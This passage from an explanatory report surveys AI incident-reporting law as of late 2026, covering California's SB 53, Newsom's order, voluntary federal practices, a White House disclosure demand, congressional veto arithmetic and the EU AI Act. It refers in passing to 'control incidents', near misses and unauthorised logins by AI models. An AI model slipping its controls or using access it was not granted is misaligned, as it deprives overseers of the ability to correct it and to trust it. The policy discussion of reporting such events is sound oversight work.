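None of the proposals had changed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident by early December 2026. OpenAI requested its amendment in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that there was time to pass it. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendment failed. Newsom's September order bound only the state agencies that had to write recommendations.

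Those recommendations are not binding either. They need legislative approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he intends to move quickly after taking office in January. Whether harmless actions must be reported will depend on how the bill defines an incident, which his promise does not specify.

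The October federal practices are voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies ask companies to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to meet any legal reporting duties they already have. A White House task force also said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to Hoefer. The task force's demand is not a statute, and Hoefer does not describe a penalty for ignoring it.

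The Next Web reports that the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from acting alone. No federal law appears to have overridden SB 53. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. SB 53 already lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then meet SB 53's reporting requirements by following the federal standards.

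Congress could create a national duty to report incidents. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract a supermajority, though he calls the evidence unclear. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. On his figures, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even with all their votes, an override could need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

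None of these American proposals would change the AI Act. The European Commission can issue guidance on the four harms in the definition of a serious incident, but it cannot add unauthorised logins to them. To require reports of such logins, EU legislators would have to amend the definition or create a separate duty to report near misses.
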